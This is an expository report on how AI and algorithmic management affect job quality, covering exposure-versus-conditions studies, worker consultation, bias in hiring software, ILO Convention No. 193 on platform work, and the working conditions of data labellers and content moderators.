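People who sell automation often promise to relieve workers of "dull, dirty and dangerous" tasks. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, examined whether AI is likely to reach such work in the United States. Yu took 21 ratings of working conditions, including contaminants, hazardous equipment, repetitive motions and freedom to make decisions, from O\*NET, a government database of occupations. Yu combined them into a score for each of 754 occupations, with higher scores meaning worse conditions, and compared the scores with two published measures of exposure to AI. One measure covers large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the other covers AI more broadly.

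Occupations more exposed to AI had better conditions on both measures. An occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure to language models scored about 0.67 standard deviations below average on conditions, where a lower score means better conditions. For the broader measure, the difference was 0.79. Part of the gap comes from differences between families of occupations, such as construction and finance. Within the same family, the differences were smaller, at 0.35 and 0.53, but still clear.

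Of the 377 occupations with worse conditions than the median, 286 were at or below the median on both measures of exposure. They include construction labourers, truck drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners. Together, these 286 occupations account for about 41 million jobs, nearly a third of the employment Yu studied.

When Yu compared occupations with similar physical demands, training requirements and wages, the association with exposure to language models shrank to 0.10 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The association with the broader measure fell to 0.19 but remained statistically significant. This suggests that AI reaches jobs with good conditions largely because it reaches desk jobs. Whatever explains the pattern, it still matters for labourers who breathe dust at work. Europe has a similar mismatch between where AI is used and where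 the hazards are. Most physical risks there have declined, but exposure to heat, chemicals and infectious materials has risen, and chatbots can do little to reduce it.

Dull work may be different, because much office work is repetitive and generative AI could relieve tedium there, as the European users' reports of less monotony suggest. Yu's score for dullness combines repetition with lack of discretion. Exposure to language models was clearly lower in occupations where people have little discretion, but its relationship with repetition was weak and could have been due to chance. Yu did not formally test the difference between the two relationships.

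Neither measure covers algorithmic management or all robots. A robot could therefore improve a job with a low exposure score, and software that manages people could make it worse. Hotel housekeeping is an example. Yu cites research in which hotel workers suggested changes to a system that assigned rooms by algorithm, because the system affected their workload and their control over the day.

### Tools that workers control and systems that control workers

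Suppose a hotel's software predicts that a room takes 30 minutes to clean, so that a cleaner can do 14 rooms in a seven-hour shift. Two of the rooms turn out to be filthy and take 50 minutes each, which puts the cleaner 40 minutes behind. If the prediction is used as a guide, the cleaner can swap a room with a colleague or leave the last one for the next shift. If the software enforces the 14 rooms and reports every delay, the cleaner has to make up the time, probably by skipping a break or lifting mattresses in a hurry. Enforcing the prediction could therefore lead to a back injury, even though the prediction is equally accurate in both cases.

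The psychologist Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that heavy demands do most harm when workers have little freedom to decide how to meet them. The same technology can therefore have opposite effects on strain, depending on how it is used. A tool that workers control can reduce demands without limiting that freedom. When a system is used to control workers, it tends to increase demands and take away the usual ways of coping, such as slowing down or changing the order of tasks.

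A survey of Danish employees supports this explanation. Holm and Lorenz (2022), whose results Henseke summarises, found that AI use was associated with higher skills in high-skilled occupations, but with a tighter work pace and less autonomy where AI gave workers instructions rather than information. The European Training Foundation likewise concludes that workers benefit most when AI supports them, and least when employers use it to control work and monitor performance. It finds the worst effects among low-paid workers in warehouses, logistics and platform work.

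Such systems have spread well beyond delivery apps. Karimova's evidence for this includes case studies of logistics and healthcare that Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez (2024) did for the ILO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Software can probably control more of the work in logistics than in healthcare, because picking goods from shelves is easier to divide into timed steps than a nurse's work with a patient. A nurse who follows a bad instruction from a computer also remains responsible for the result, which is a strong reason for hospitals to let nurses override such instructions.

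This difference between sectors also makes the explanation hard to test, because professionals tend to get tools while warehouse workers tend to get systems that direct them. Researchers would need to compare people who do the same job with the same software but have different rights to override it. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) imagines two factories that differ in this way. In one, supervisors see the AI's recommendations and pass on orders, while in the other, operators see the recommendations directly and may reject them. Espinal Maya expects the second factory to be more productive and lose fewer staff, but real comparisons are scarce. In a review of 120 papers on AI and related technology at work, 87 dealt with psychosocial outcomes and only 14 with who has the authority to decide.

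Workers who are free to reject a tool's advice can still be overloaded if someone else sets their targets. Staff at the technology company in the Berkeley study sent prompts at lunch without being told to, and some of them felt busier. If their employer had come to expect the extra output, they could not have done less work, even though they would still have been free to close the program.

Clerical workers may be both helped and monitored by AI, because they are among the workers most exposed to generative AI and among those most often managed by software. If researchers asked a clerk only about the AI assistant that drafts dull letters, they would probably conclude that AI had improved the job and miss the strain caused by software that counts how many letters the clerk sends.

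## Whether workers have a say and legal protection

When the British telecoms company BT let its repair technicians help design the AI system that assigns their jobs, productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third. Giving workers a say in how their employer uses AI may therefore matter a good deal, though few researchers have compared similar workplaces where workers do and do not have a say.

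Ghosh and colleagues left three ILO elements out of their six aspects of job decency: representation, equal treatment and social security. Hiring software can undermine equal treatment, and many of the people who label data for AI systems lack social security. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a treaty that deals with all three elements for people who work through digital platforms. It does not cover employees of ordinary firms that use software to manage them.

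### Whether consultation makes a difference

BT's managers used to assign repair jobs to technicians. Under the new system, AI gives each technician a list of suitable jobs that fits the company's productivity targets, and the technician chooses from it. BT built the software itself, and both managers and technicians understood that people in the field needed room to deal with problems the software didn't account for. *AI in human resource management*, an ILO working paper by Berg and Johnston (2025), takes the results from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. Berg and Johnston mention no comparison group, so other changes at BT could explain part of the improvement.

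BT also let the technicians help with the design and gave them a choice of jobs. An employer could offer that choice without consulting anyone, and might get the same results. The case fits the idea that people cope better with AI they can control, but it is weaker evidence that consultation itself helps.

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested consultation more directly, in a laboratory experiment for the OECD. Workers in three German manufacturing firms tried out a simulated algorithmic management system, and Milanez altered the system to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council (the body that represents a German firm's staff) then discussed how to design it. They agreed on a version they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

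This is encouraging because it suggests that both sides could gain. But the participants judged a simulation, and a design that seems fair in a meeting can feel different after six months of night shifts. German firms with works councils are also used to this kind of discussion. Milanez calls for larger experiments in other sectors and countries.

The broadest evidence comes from surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. According to the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, workers reported better outcomes where employers had consulted or trained them. But firms that consult workers may have been better employers before they adopted AI.

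Gallup reports that 55% of employees in an American study of job quality had less say over the adoption of new technology than they thought they should have. The share was higher for pay (69%) and lower for working conditions (48%). Earlier research found that people with a larger gap between the say they had and the say they thought they should have were less satisfied with their jobs, though dissatisfied people may also be the ones who most want change.

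### Information, consultation and bargaining

The ILO's definition of social dialogue includes everything from exchanging information to collective bargaining, and these give workers very different amounts of power. Informing staff can mean announcing a monitoring system the day before it starts. An employer who consults staff has to listen to them but can go ahead anyway. In collective bargaining, a union can refuse to agree and can often call a strike. If researchers ask only whether "consultation" took place, they may therefore count a staff email and months of negotiation as the same thing.

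*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, archives, news reports and earlier research to study what worker representatives have done about AI on five continents. The cases include the American actors' union, which sought rules on AI in film, television and games; hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas; and Korean unions that challenged facial recognition at a shipbuilder. The paper concludes that dialogue works better when employers cannot easily escape it, institutions support a collective voice for workers, and unions also stand up for people outside the core workforce.

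Suppose a call-centre union wins limits on monitoring that cost the company £50,000 a year. If the company can escape the agreement by moving the calls to a non-union contractor for a single payment of £40,000, the agreement probably won't last. If the law sets the same limits for contractors, the company no longer has that reason to move the calls. However, worker representatives took some action in all the cases, so the cases cannot show what would have happened without it.

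Much of the dialogue above company level has produced guidance. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* reports that employers and unions in European insurance agreed a declaration on AI in March 2021. Governments, employers and workers have since agreed conclusions at an ILO meeting on AI in manufacturing, which employs nearly 500 million people, according to Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector*. IndustriALL, a global federation of manufacturing unions, welcomed the conclusions' references to stronger labour inspection and to social protection for workers in all types of employment.

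Such conclusions are not binding. *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, by TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, criticizes new OECD guidance on AI for covering only information and consultation and not acknowledging the importance of collective bargaining.

### How hiring and evaluation software discriminates

Berg and Johnston judge personnel software by its objective, its data and its programming. In recruitment, they think the objective is a bigger problem than unrepresentative data, which critics usually concentrate on. Employers want the applicant who will do the job best, but nobody can define that in terms a computer can measure, so the software measures a proxy instead.

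Some of the proxies are poor. In a 2024 pilot, the Treasury Board of Canada looked for recruits with a "growth mindset" by using software that transcribed their interviews and counted words such as "growth", "development" and "learning". An applicant who had retrained twice but described it in other words would presumably score lower than one who had read about the method and used those words. Another employer's program rejected an engineer because he had a Bachelor of Arts rather than a Bachelor of Science. Other systems infer applicants' willingness to take risks from a game in which they inflate a digital balloon.

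A poor proxy becomes discriminatory when it affects one group more than another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally able women apply for a job, and 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a career gap. If the software rejects everyone with a gap, 900 men and 600 women remain. Women are a third less likely than men to pass the screening, even though the software has no data on anyone's sex.

Software can also learn such a rule from past decisions. If a firm's managers have tended to promote people without career gaps, a program that looks for applicants who resemble those promoted will also favour people without gaps. More data from the same firm would only confirm the pattern. Similarly, pay software that predicts what salary each person will accept could offer women less. Berg and Johnston cite research showing that women are more likely than equally qualified men to accept a low offer.

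Discrimination can begin before anyone applies for a job. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook, and fewer women than men saw it. They attribute this to advertisers paying more to reach women. If it costs 10 cents to show an advertisement to a man and 15 cents to show it to a woman, a program that maximizes views for $300 will show it to 3,000 men and no women. The actual gap was smaller, but it could arise without anyone intending to discriminate. In a 2020 audit of Facebook, women were still more likely to see advertisements for secretarial and nursing jobs, and men for construction jobs.

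Software that evaluates people already in a job has similar faults. Researchers fitted slaughterhouse workers with sensors and had a program classify their movements as productive or unproductive, but it made no allowance for unexpected problems on the line. A worker who stands still because a machine has jammed looks idle. If a firm gives its oldest machines to its newest migrant workers, their scores will be lower for a reason unrelated to effort. Some call centres use personality traits and demographic information to match workers with customers, and Berg and Johnston find no scientific support for the inferences involved.

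Software that reads applicants' social media could harm worker representation. Berg and Johnston warn that it might exclude someone because of past union activity, and the applicant would probably never learn why.

### The case that software can reduce bias

People also discriminate, and software has some advantages over them. It can ask every applicant the same questions, while a manager may get tired or favour someone from their old school. Software is also easier to test. An auditor can submit the same CV thousands of times, changing only the name, which would be impossible with a manager. If the results differ, the developer can correct the program for every future applicant at once. Developers of pay software argue that it can also detect unfair pay differences that managers have overlooked.

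Berg and Johnston accept that human interviewers also rely on doubtful signs of ability, but they object that replacing the interviewer with a program does not solve this problem. They present the reduction of bias mainly as a claim by the technology's supporters. They also point out that suppliers keep their data and code secret, so an employer who buys a system often cannot explain its decisions. A program that is easy to test offers little advantage if nobody with an interest in the result can test it.

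A fair comparison would give the same applicants to the software and to experienced recruiters, then check whom each had wrongly rejected. This is difficult because a firm never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Until there are more such tests, it seems reasonable to think that software could reduce bias where someone checks it regularly, and that an unchecked system could apply one mistaken rule to far more applicants than any single manager would see.

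A careful approach to automated recruitment can take a lot of work. At one multinational company, the first recruitment program identified different candidates as promising than managers did, so the developers asked the managers to record their reasons and retrained it. After two years, the company settled on a mixture of human and automated selection, using a simpler statistical method that people could explain. Berg and Johnston regard this as a good example. However, a program that learns from managers' reasons can also learn their prejudices, so agreement with managers is a poor test of fairness.

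### Whom Convention No. 193 covers

Software sets pay and assigns work most extensively on digital platforms, which are the subject of the Convention that the ILO's Conference adopted on 12 June 2026. It is the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million platform workers in 2023, a wide range that suggests they are hard to count.

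The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a business or person that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can take place online or at a particular location, so the definition covers both a translator who finds jobs on a website and a bicycle courier. The Convention applies to employees and the self-employed, in both the formal and informal economies. A state may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise, but it must first consult employers and workers and then give the ILO its reasons.

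| Subject | What a ratifying state must ensure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Platforms pay what they owe on time and in full, and explain deductions | The minimum wage is guaranteed only to employees |
| Safety | Measures to prevent accidents and illness, and a right to leave work that seems imminently and seriously dangerous | Responsibilities can vary with a worker's employment status |
| Classification | Correct status, judged mainly by the facts of the work and the pay | No presumption that a worker is an employee |
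| Social security | Access on terms no worse than for other workers of the same status | No improvement where self-employed people in general lack cover |
| Automated systems | Platforms tell workers and their representatives beforehand how software affects their conditions and access to work | No specific right to negotiate over the software |
| Deactivation | A ban on closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | Harsh but lawful grounds remain possible |

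Whether a worker is classified as an employee determines several of their other rights. A state only has to "give consideration" to a minimum wage for workers who are not employees. If a country's self-employed workers have no sick pay, the country can also leave self-employed couriers without it and still comply.

The rules on automated decisions apply regardless of a worker's employment status, though states may take status into account. Suppose software closes a self-employed courier's account because customers rated her badly in a week when roads were shut. If her country has put the Convention into effect, she can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must involve a person to an "appropriate" extent. She can also ask to see the personal data behind the decision and have mistakes corrected. But if the ratings were accurate and national law allows platforms to drop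 workers for poor ratings, her account may stay closed.

The explanation could also be vague, because states must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information and a platform might argue that how it weighs ratings is a trade secret.

### Objections, the vote and ratification

At the 2025 Conference, the United States, China and the employers' group argued that rules on algorithms went beyond the ILO's mandate and intruded on commercial matters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights*. The dispute is over whether a platform's software manages workers or only arranges a transaction between a customer and a supplier. The objection has some merit, because a program that sets a courier's fee may also set the customer's price, which competition law normally covers. But the ILO has regulated what foremen may do since 1919, and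 a program that decides who gets work, at what rate and for how long does much the same job.

A year later, 406 delegates voted for the Convention, 8 voted against, and 36 abstained, according to GS Times' *ILO Adopts Convention No. 193 on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. With so few votes against, the employers cannot have opposed it as a bloc. Loose wording may have helped it pass. The articles on automated systems stayed in the final text, but they require "responsible use" and "appropriate human involvement" without defining either, so each government will have much freedom to decide what they mean.

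The Convention comes into force twelve months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, and it binds only states that have ratified it. The Conference adopted it in June 2026, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027. For each state that ratifies later, the rules apply twelve months after its own ratification. For now, the Convention's influence depends on governments choosing to copy its rules and unions citing it in negotiations.

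### Employees of ordinary firms

A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set her pace of work is not a platform worker under the Convention, because the warehouse does not offer her labour at a customer's request. The same is true of most bank clerks and hotel cleaners. In Eurofound's survey, most of the employees whose performance was monitored by software presumably worked for ordinary firms too.

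Such employees are better off than self-employed couriers in other ways. They usually have a minimum wage, social security and some protection against dismissal, and they are covered by any older ILO Conventions on discrimination, safety and bargaining that their governments have ratified. But Convention No. 193 does not give them advance notice of automated systems, a written explanation of adverse decisions, or human involvement in reviewing those decisions. They depend on national law or a collective agreement for these protections. A courier could therefore have a right to know why software cut off her work, while a warehouse employee in the same city has no equivalent right when software recommends her dismissal.

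### What AI ethics guidelines leave out

Companies, governments and other bodies have also written voluntary guidelines on AI ethics. In an ILO working paper of October 2026, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan examine how well these guidelines cover work. They cite a review of 245 guidelines. More than 60% discussed AI in the context of work, but fewer than 20% mentioned the ILO or its standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

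*Governing AI in the World of Work*, by Samaan and co-authors, used language models to sort the guidelines' contents into seven themes. Work was not one of them, although most guidelines raised some concern about it. Counting mentions is an imperfect measure because a guideline can forbid discrimination in hiring without naming the ILO, and language models can misread a text. The ILO also has an interest in its own standards being seen as important.

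Agustí-Panareda and Samaan compared the values that underlie the ILO's standards with five common principles of AI ethics: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and explicability. They found considerable agreement on the first three, but saw no "clear ethical equivalent" to collective bargaining in the AI ethics guidelines. AI ethics mostly concerns individuals, while labour standards give more weight to collective representation.

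Because of this omission, a company could follow a guideline based on explanation and consent and still leave its staff with no means of changing anything. Suppose a hotel tells each cleaner exactly how its software sets a target of 14 rooms a shift, and each cleaner agrees to it. A cleaner who thinks 14 rooms are too many can only accept the target or risk her job, because the hotel can easily replace one person. It would find it much harder to replace all of them, so a union might get the target reduced to 12.

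### The people who label data and moderate content

Generative AI and driverless cars depend on people who prepare and check data. Some outline the pedestrians and traffic lights in photographs, which can take up to two hours per image. Others rank a chatbot's answers so developers can train it to give better ones. Content moderators look at violence and abuse to keep it out of social media or training data. Many work for outsourcing companies, and others do small jobs on "microtask" platforms, which pay by the piece.

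ILO researchers surveyed such workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. Rani and Williams (2026), in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, summarise the results, based on a book chapter they wrote with Nora Gobel. An earlier brief from the same research programme, Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), in *Development of AI*, gives hourly pay in US dollars:

| Workers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| India, microtask platforms | 3.7 | 1.7 |
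| India, outsourcing companies | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Kenya, microtask platforms | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Kenya, outsourcing companies | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Rani and Williams put the Indian platform average slightly higher, at $3.9, and find it surprising that platforms pay as much as outsourcing companies or more. But in both countries the median platform worker earns less than the median employee of an outsourcing company, and a minority of high earners raises the platform average in India. At $1.10 an hour, someone working 40 hours a week in Kenya earns about $190 a month.

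Platform workers also struggle to find enough work. About 80% of those surveyed in Kenya said a lack of available tasks held them back, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *What if decent work was universal?*, and nearly all wanted more work. Some would probably count as underemployed by the ILO's measure.

Outsourcing companies usually give their workers formal contracts, but Rani and Williams found that these often did not prevent arbitrary dismissal or unexplained pay deductions. In Kenya, jobs frequently lasted only as long as a client's project. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi said she had repeatedly spent months "on the bench", without a stable income or any idea when work would resume. Rani and colleagues report that only a very small proportion of workers were salaried employees with formal contracts,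 so most of the contracts were presumably temporary.

Social protection was worse still. More than half of the outsourcing workers surveyed in India had no social security, and in Kenya few had insurance for workplace injuries or retirement. Many workers in both countries had no paid holidays, sick leave or maternity benefits.

The workers averaged more than 40 hours a week, often in rotating shifts that included nights. Some moderators had to deal with an item every 50 seconds, which left no time to recover from a disturbing one. In Kenya, there were reports of chronic insomnia and panic attacks. Non-disclosure agreements made matters worse by restricting some workers to doctors their company had approved. Kleshcheva describes how some recruits in India did not know what they would have to watch until they had started, and then could not discuss it even with their families.

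Rani and Williams give no rates of illness or sample sizes, so their health findings show what can happen but not how often. The surveys are also three or four years old. More recent research has similar findings, though much of it involves people who campaign on the issue. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Mathenge, Okinyi and colleagues, 2025) describes precarious conditions, and several of the researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union. Members of the union also worked on *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), which used the European Union's data protection law to investigate conditions in Africa. Union membership gives the researchers access to people who would otherwise stay silent because of non-disclosure agreements, but it may also give them more contact with those who have had the worst experiences.

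These jobs do create employment. Rani and colleagues explain that workers took them because they lacked better openings, although about half had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some outsourcing companies attracted workers by suggesting they could become data scientists. One Indian annotator realised after three months that labelling pictures for cars had not taught her data science, and another relied on her school biology to label medical scans. To judge whether AI has improved these people's working lives, a researcher would also need to know what they could have earned elsewhere in the same city.

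Convention No. 193 should help workers who find tasks on platforms, since it covers online work. Its coverage of outsourcing companies' staff is less clear, because these companies may not count as platforms or as intermediaries for them. Protection would also depend mainly on the country where people work, so ratification by Kenya would matter more to a moderator in Nairobi than ratification by the United States.

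### Why studies of AI's users miss these workers

Most research on AI and job quality starts with people who use AI or whose occupations it could affect. This approach can miss data labellers, who help to make AI. A labeller could truthfully tell a survey that her job does not involve using AI, and her occupation's exposure score would not reflect the work that AI has created for her. A European survey would also not reach her if she lives in Kenya.

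Rani and colleagues cite a French company that sold shops a supposedly automated system for detecting theft. Workers in Madagascar were watching the shops' cameras live, for lower pay than the shops' staff. A study of only the French shops might have credited AI with relieving the staff of a tedious task.

Rani and Williams point out that most AI laws protect the people who use a system and largely ignore those who helped build it. They propose that AI companies disclose where people prepared their training data and submit to independent audits of working conditions, much as electronics firms report on the minerals they buy. They also want legal limits on exposure to traumatic material, and access to independent mental health care for at least two years after a moderator leaves the job, because post-traumatic stress can appear late.

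Disclosure would help researchers too. If a hospital's AI tool spares 1,000 doctors some paperwork and leaves 50 moderators with insomnia, a survey of only the doctors will show an improvement and miss the harm. A researcher who knew which companies supplied the data could ask both groups the same questions about hours, pay, health and security, and report the results side by side.

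## Whether the framework captures what matters

A survey could reach everyone affected by an AI tool, from the doctor to the data labeller, and still include the wrong questions. Some critics of the ILO's framework say it covers so much that nobody can measure it. Others say it leaves out autonomy, the use of skills and meaning, which AI may change more than it changes hours or pay. Satisfying both groups is hard because adding these aspects would make the framework even harder to measure.

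### Too broad to measure

*The quality of employment and decent work* (Burchell, Sehnbruch and colleagues, 2014) argues that researchers can't measure decent work consistently across countries, and can't measure it at the level of a single job either. Single jobs are a problem because the concept mixes several levels. Forced labour happens to a person, a dangerous machine belongs to a workplace, and social protection laws belong to a country. Researchers therefore can't easily give each worker a score and compare women with men, or migrants with everyone else. Burchell and colleagues also think social dialogue is better seen as a cause of decent work than as part of it.

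They blame the way the ILO introduced decent work. It announced the idea as a mission statement, so nobody could tell which parts were fixed values and which parts researchers could revise. *Human Development and Decent Work*, by the same four researchers, reports that even ILO officials compiling country profiles had to look up the definition on the internet. Early attempts to measure decent work also went badly. One ranking put Russia and Tanzania ahead of Italy and Spain, and another index needed 71 variables, far more than most poor countries collect.

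The ILO's case for a broad definition predates these criticisms. Somavia told the Conference in 1999 that "an ILO without internal consensus is an ILO without external influence", and a narrower definition would have given someone reason to object. Workers and employers want different things on wages, contracts and job stability, and *Human Development and Decent Work* concedes that they may agree on little beyond having fewer accidents. According to the literature review *What Is Decent Work?*, feminist scholars also welcome the broad definition because it made room on the ILO's agenda for protecting informal work.

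The economist Guy Standing criticized decent work as a bundle of platitudes that were hard to oppose and easy to ignore. Convention No. 193 suggests that he was too harsh, since employers, unions and governments agreed on binding rules for platform work. But the convention's loose wording is an example of what he criticized.

A narrower list would not have avoided the bargaining. The European Commission proposed ten dimensions of work quality, but after negotiations EU leaders agreed in 2001 on 18 indicators that left out wages. Burchell and colleagues think Europe made progress mainly because it had a good survey, in which workers in every country answered the same questions. In 2012, Francis Green and Tarek Mostafa used the survey to score each respondent's job on earnings, prospects, working time and intrinsic quality. Anyone can average these individual scores by sex, age or country,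 but a national figure is hard to break down into such groups.

The objection about single jobs is weaker than it was in 2014, because two questionnaires now measure decent work for individual workers, though only by covering some of the elements and leaving out national laws. The objection about comparing countries still holds for most of the list, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence on software and strain comes from Europe.

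### What other frameworks include

*Decent Work and The Quality of Work and Employment* (Green, 2021) treats job quality as a narrower concept than decent work. But a comparison of four frameworks shows that a narrower concept can still include things the broader one leaves out.

| Framework | Dimensions | Effects of AI it would largely miss |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | The ten substantive elements | Less freedom to decide how to work; unused skills; a faster pace; less recognition |
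| Eurofound | Physical environment; social environment; working time quality; work intensity; skills and discretion; prospects; earnings | Applicants whom nobody hires; lost pensions or sick pay; weaker unions |
| OECD | Earnings quality; labour market security; quality of the working environment | Work that spreads into the evening; biased promotion; weaker unions |
| UN Economic Commission for Europe | Safety and ethics; income and benefits; working time and work-life balance; security and social protection; social dialogue; skills and training; relationships and motivation | Applicants whom nobody hires |

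The OECD's list covers less than its labels suggest, because "labour market security" means the risk and cost of unemployment, and "quality of the working environment" combines pressures such as tight deadlines with resources such as autonomy. The UN commission's list comes closest to covering everything, because it keeps most of the ILO's concerns and adds workers' motivation, which includes their autonomy. But statistical offices choose what to report from it, and a country can't report on a dimension if it lacks the data. None of the four lists has a separate dimension for recognition or social standing.

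Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* shows why autonomy and skills need questions of their own. In 2024, 76% of EU workers had opportunities to learn new things at work, but only 44% had enough opportunities to use their existing skills and knowledge. Since 2010, access to training has improved, but workers have become less able to influence how work is organised or to apply their own ideas. The ILO's indicator for recent job training would have captured the improvement in training but not the loss of influence.

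Defenders of the ILO's list can reply that the list describes a minimum. A government can limit the working week to 48 hours, but it can't make people find their work worthwhile by law. People also disagree about what makes work meaningful, so a global standard might impose one group's taste on everyone else.

This is a good reason to leave out meaning, but a weaker one to leave out autonomy. Whether a worker may change the order of her tasks is a fact about the job, which a law or collective agreement can change. Low control is also linked to poor mental health, so it relates to the ILO's existing concern with safety. Eurofound, which faced a similar choice, emphasised wages, hours and safety in its earlier work and later added autonomy, work intensity and the use of skills. Houngbo already counts autonomy and work intensity as part of job quality, so the ILO could extend its indicators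 without changing its view of what a good job is.

### When decency and meaning move apart

Ghosh and colleagues asked 24 people about hours, pay and security, and also about how AI would change what makes their work meaningful. The interviews show how much a list of minimum conditions can leave out. The table gives five of the aspects they covered.

| Aspect | IT workers | Restaurant and bar staff | Doctors |
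|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 keep it or gain more | 7 keep it; 1 gains more | 4 keep it; 4 lose some |
| Mental stimulation | 6 stimulating new problems; 2 less | 3 more; 1 no change; 4 less | 4 stimulating or demanding in new ways; 4 less |
| Relations with colleagues | General agreement that they would deepen | 3 more contact; 5 less | 4 no change; 2 deeper; 2 less contact |
| Social image | 5 no change; 2 worse or at risk | 8 better | 6 no change; 1 less respect; 1 more genuine respect |
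| Credit and recognition | 6 still appreciated; 2 less | 4 no change; 4 less | 4 still appreciated; 4 less |

The doctors were hopeful about stress and hours, but half of them expected less credit for their work, and half expected to lose some autonomy because AI would make decisions for them. One doctor explained that colleagues earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that others have missed. If AI sends every doctor the same reminder, the patient benefits but no doctor stands out. Better software would therefore increase both the benefit to patients and the loss of recognition for doctors.

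Six of the eight doctors expected no change in how the public sees them, although Ghosh and colleagues summarise the answers as a decline in social image as well. The doctors were mostly concerned about credit at work.

The restaurant and bar staff expected almost the reverse. They thought their hours and prospects would improve little, but all eight expected their social standing to rise because people would know they could work with AI. At work, though, four expected less recognition because they would be competing with the AI, and five expected less contact with colleagues because there would be fewer staff.

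That gain in standing may not last. Five of the IT workers expected AI to leave their image unchanged because everybody would be using it. One compared AI to laptops, saying that 40 years ago people might have thought a laptop owner was getting all the help, but that nobody notices laptops now. If waiters gain respect because few of them work with AI, they will presumably lose it once every restaurant has an AI system.

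Most participants expected their work to stay meaningful overall: six of the IT workers, five of the restaurant and bar staff and seven of the doctors. Although these answers are forecasts, they show that conditions and meaning need not change together. A researcher who asked only about conditions would conclude that AI would improve the doctors' jobs and do little for the waiters. They would miss what half the doctors expected to lose and what all the waiters expected to gain.

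### Good scores that may not last

Another objection concerns what a good score means. In *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 experienced online freelancers in Kenya between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers use platforms such as Upwork to find work like coding, writing and transcription. The study is not about AI, but it is a rare attempt to apply most of the ILO's framework to individual workers. It covers nine elements, but not work that should be abolished or the economic and social context.

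| Element | Average scores, from 0 to 4 unless stated |
|---|---|
| Employment opportunities | Access to work through platforms 2.48; alternative work 2.38; hardship without platforms 2.75 |
| Adequate earnings and productive work | Financial satisfaction 2.37; consistent income 1.30; developing and using skills 2.60 |
| Decent working time | Control over schedule and power to negotiate 2.18 |
| Combining work, family and personal life | Satisfaction with work and private life 2.93 |
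| Stability and security of work | Stability and growth 2.81 |
| Equal opportunity and treatment | Inclusion 3.08; protection under platform policies 1.12 |
| Safe work environment | Well-being and safety 3.07; stress 1.54 (lower is better) |
| Social security | Health care compared with a traditional job 1.77 (2 means no change) |
| Social dialogue | Freedom of expression 2.20; clients' attention to concerns 1.62; say in platform decisions 1.07; opportunities for collective action 0.16 out of 1 |

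The freelancers gave high ratings to inclusion, safety and private life, and low ratings to steady income, protection and influence. The scale for collective action stops at 1, which makes its score look worse than it is, but the score would still be only about 0.6 on the scale used for most other items.

Latif argues that even the good scores are hard to interpret, because a single survey can't show whether a condition will last or who sustains it. One freelancer had no work in December, but in January several clients could reply at once, all wanting the work within a month. A survey in either month would have given a misleading picture of his year. The stability score has a similar weakness, because freelancers build security through ratings and repeat clients, and a platform can wipe out both by restricting their region.

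Some of the scores also depend on unpaid work. Participants averaged 38.8 paid hours a week and another 19.7 hours on unpaid tasks such as looking for jobs and writing proposals. Paid hours alone fall well below the ILO's limit of 48, but the total of 58.5 exceeds it. Someone who charges $10 an hour and works these averages earns about $6.63 per hour worked (38.8 × 10 ÷ 58.5). Half of the participants spent ten hours or less on unpaid tasks, so a minority with very long unpaid hours pulls the average up.

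The high score for inclusion also depends on effort by the workers. Some freelancers said they had learned to spot and avoid clients who were likely to be prejudiced. One was convinced that he would see better jobs if he changed only the location on his profile to the United States. Day-to-day dealings can be polite because a worker has already passed up work from clients who would have been rude, and only people with enough offers can do that.

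These are strong arguments against relying on a single survey, but they hardly count against the ILO's elements. Researchers could repeat the survey every few months, and Latif's questionnaire shows that a survey can measure unpaid hours if it asks about them. Latif also wants to keep decent work as the minimum standard. The sample probably makes freelancing look better than it is, because all the participants had at least a year's experience and people who had given up were not surveyed.

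The same problem can arise in an office, where an employee may rate her workload as manageable only because she finishes checking the AI's drafts at home.

### What people are free to do

Latif explains what the scores leave out by using the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. Its central idea is that a person's well-being depends on what they are really free to do and be. Sen calls the things a person achieves, such as earning an income or staying healthy, "functionings". "Capabilities" are the real freedoms to achieve them and to choose between worthwhile alternatives.

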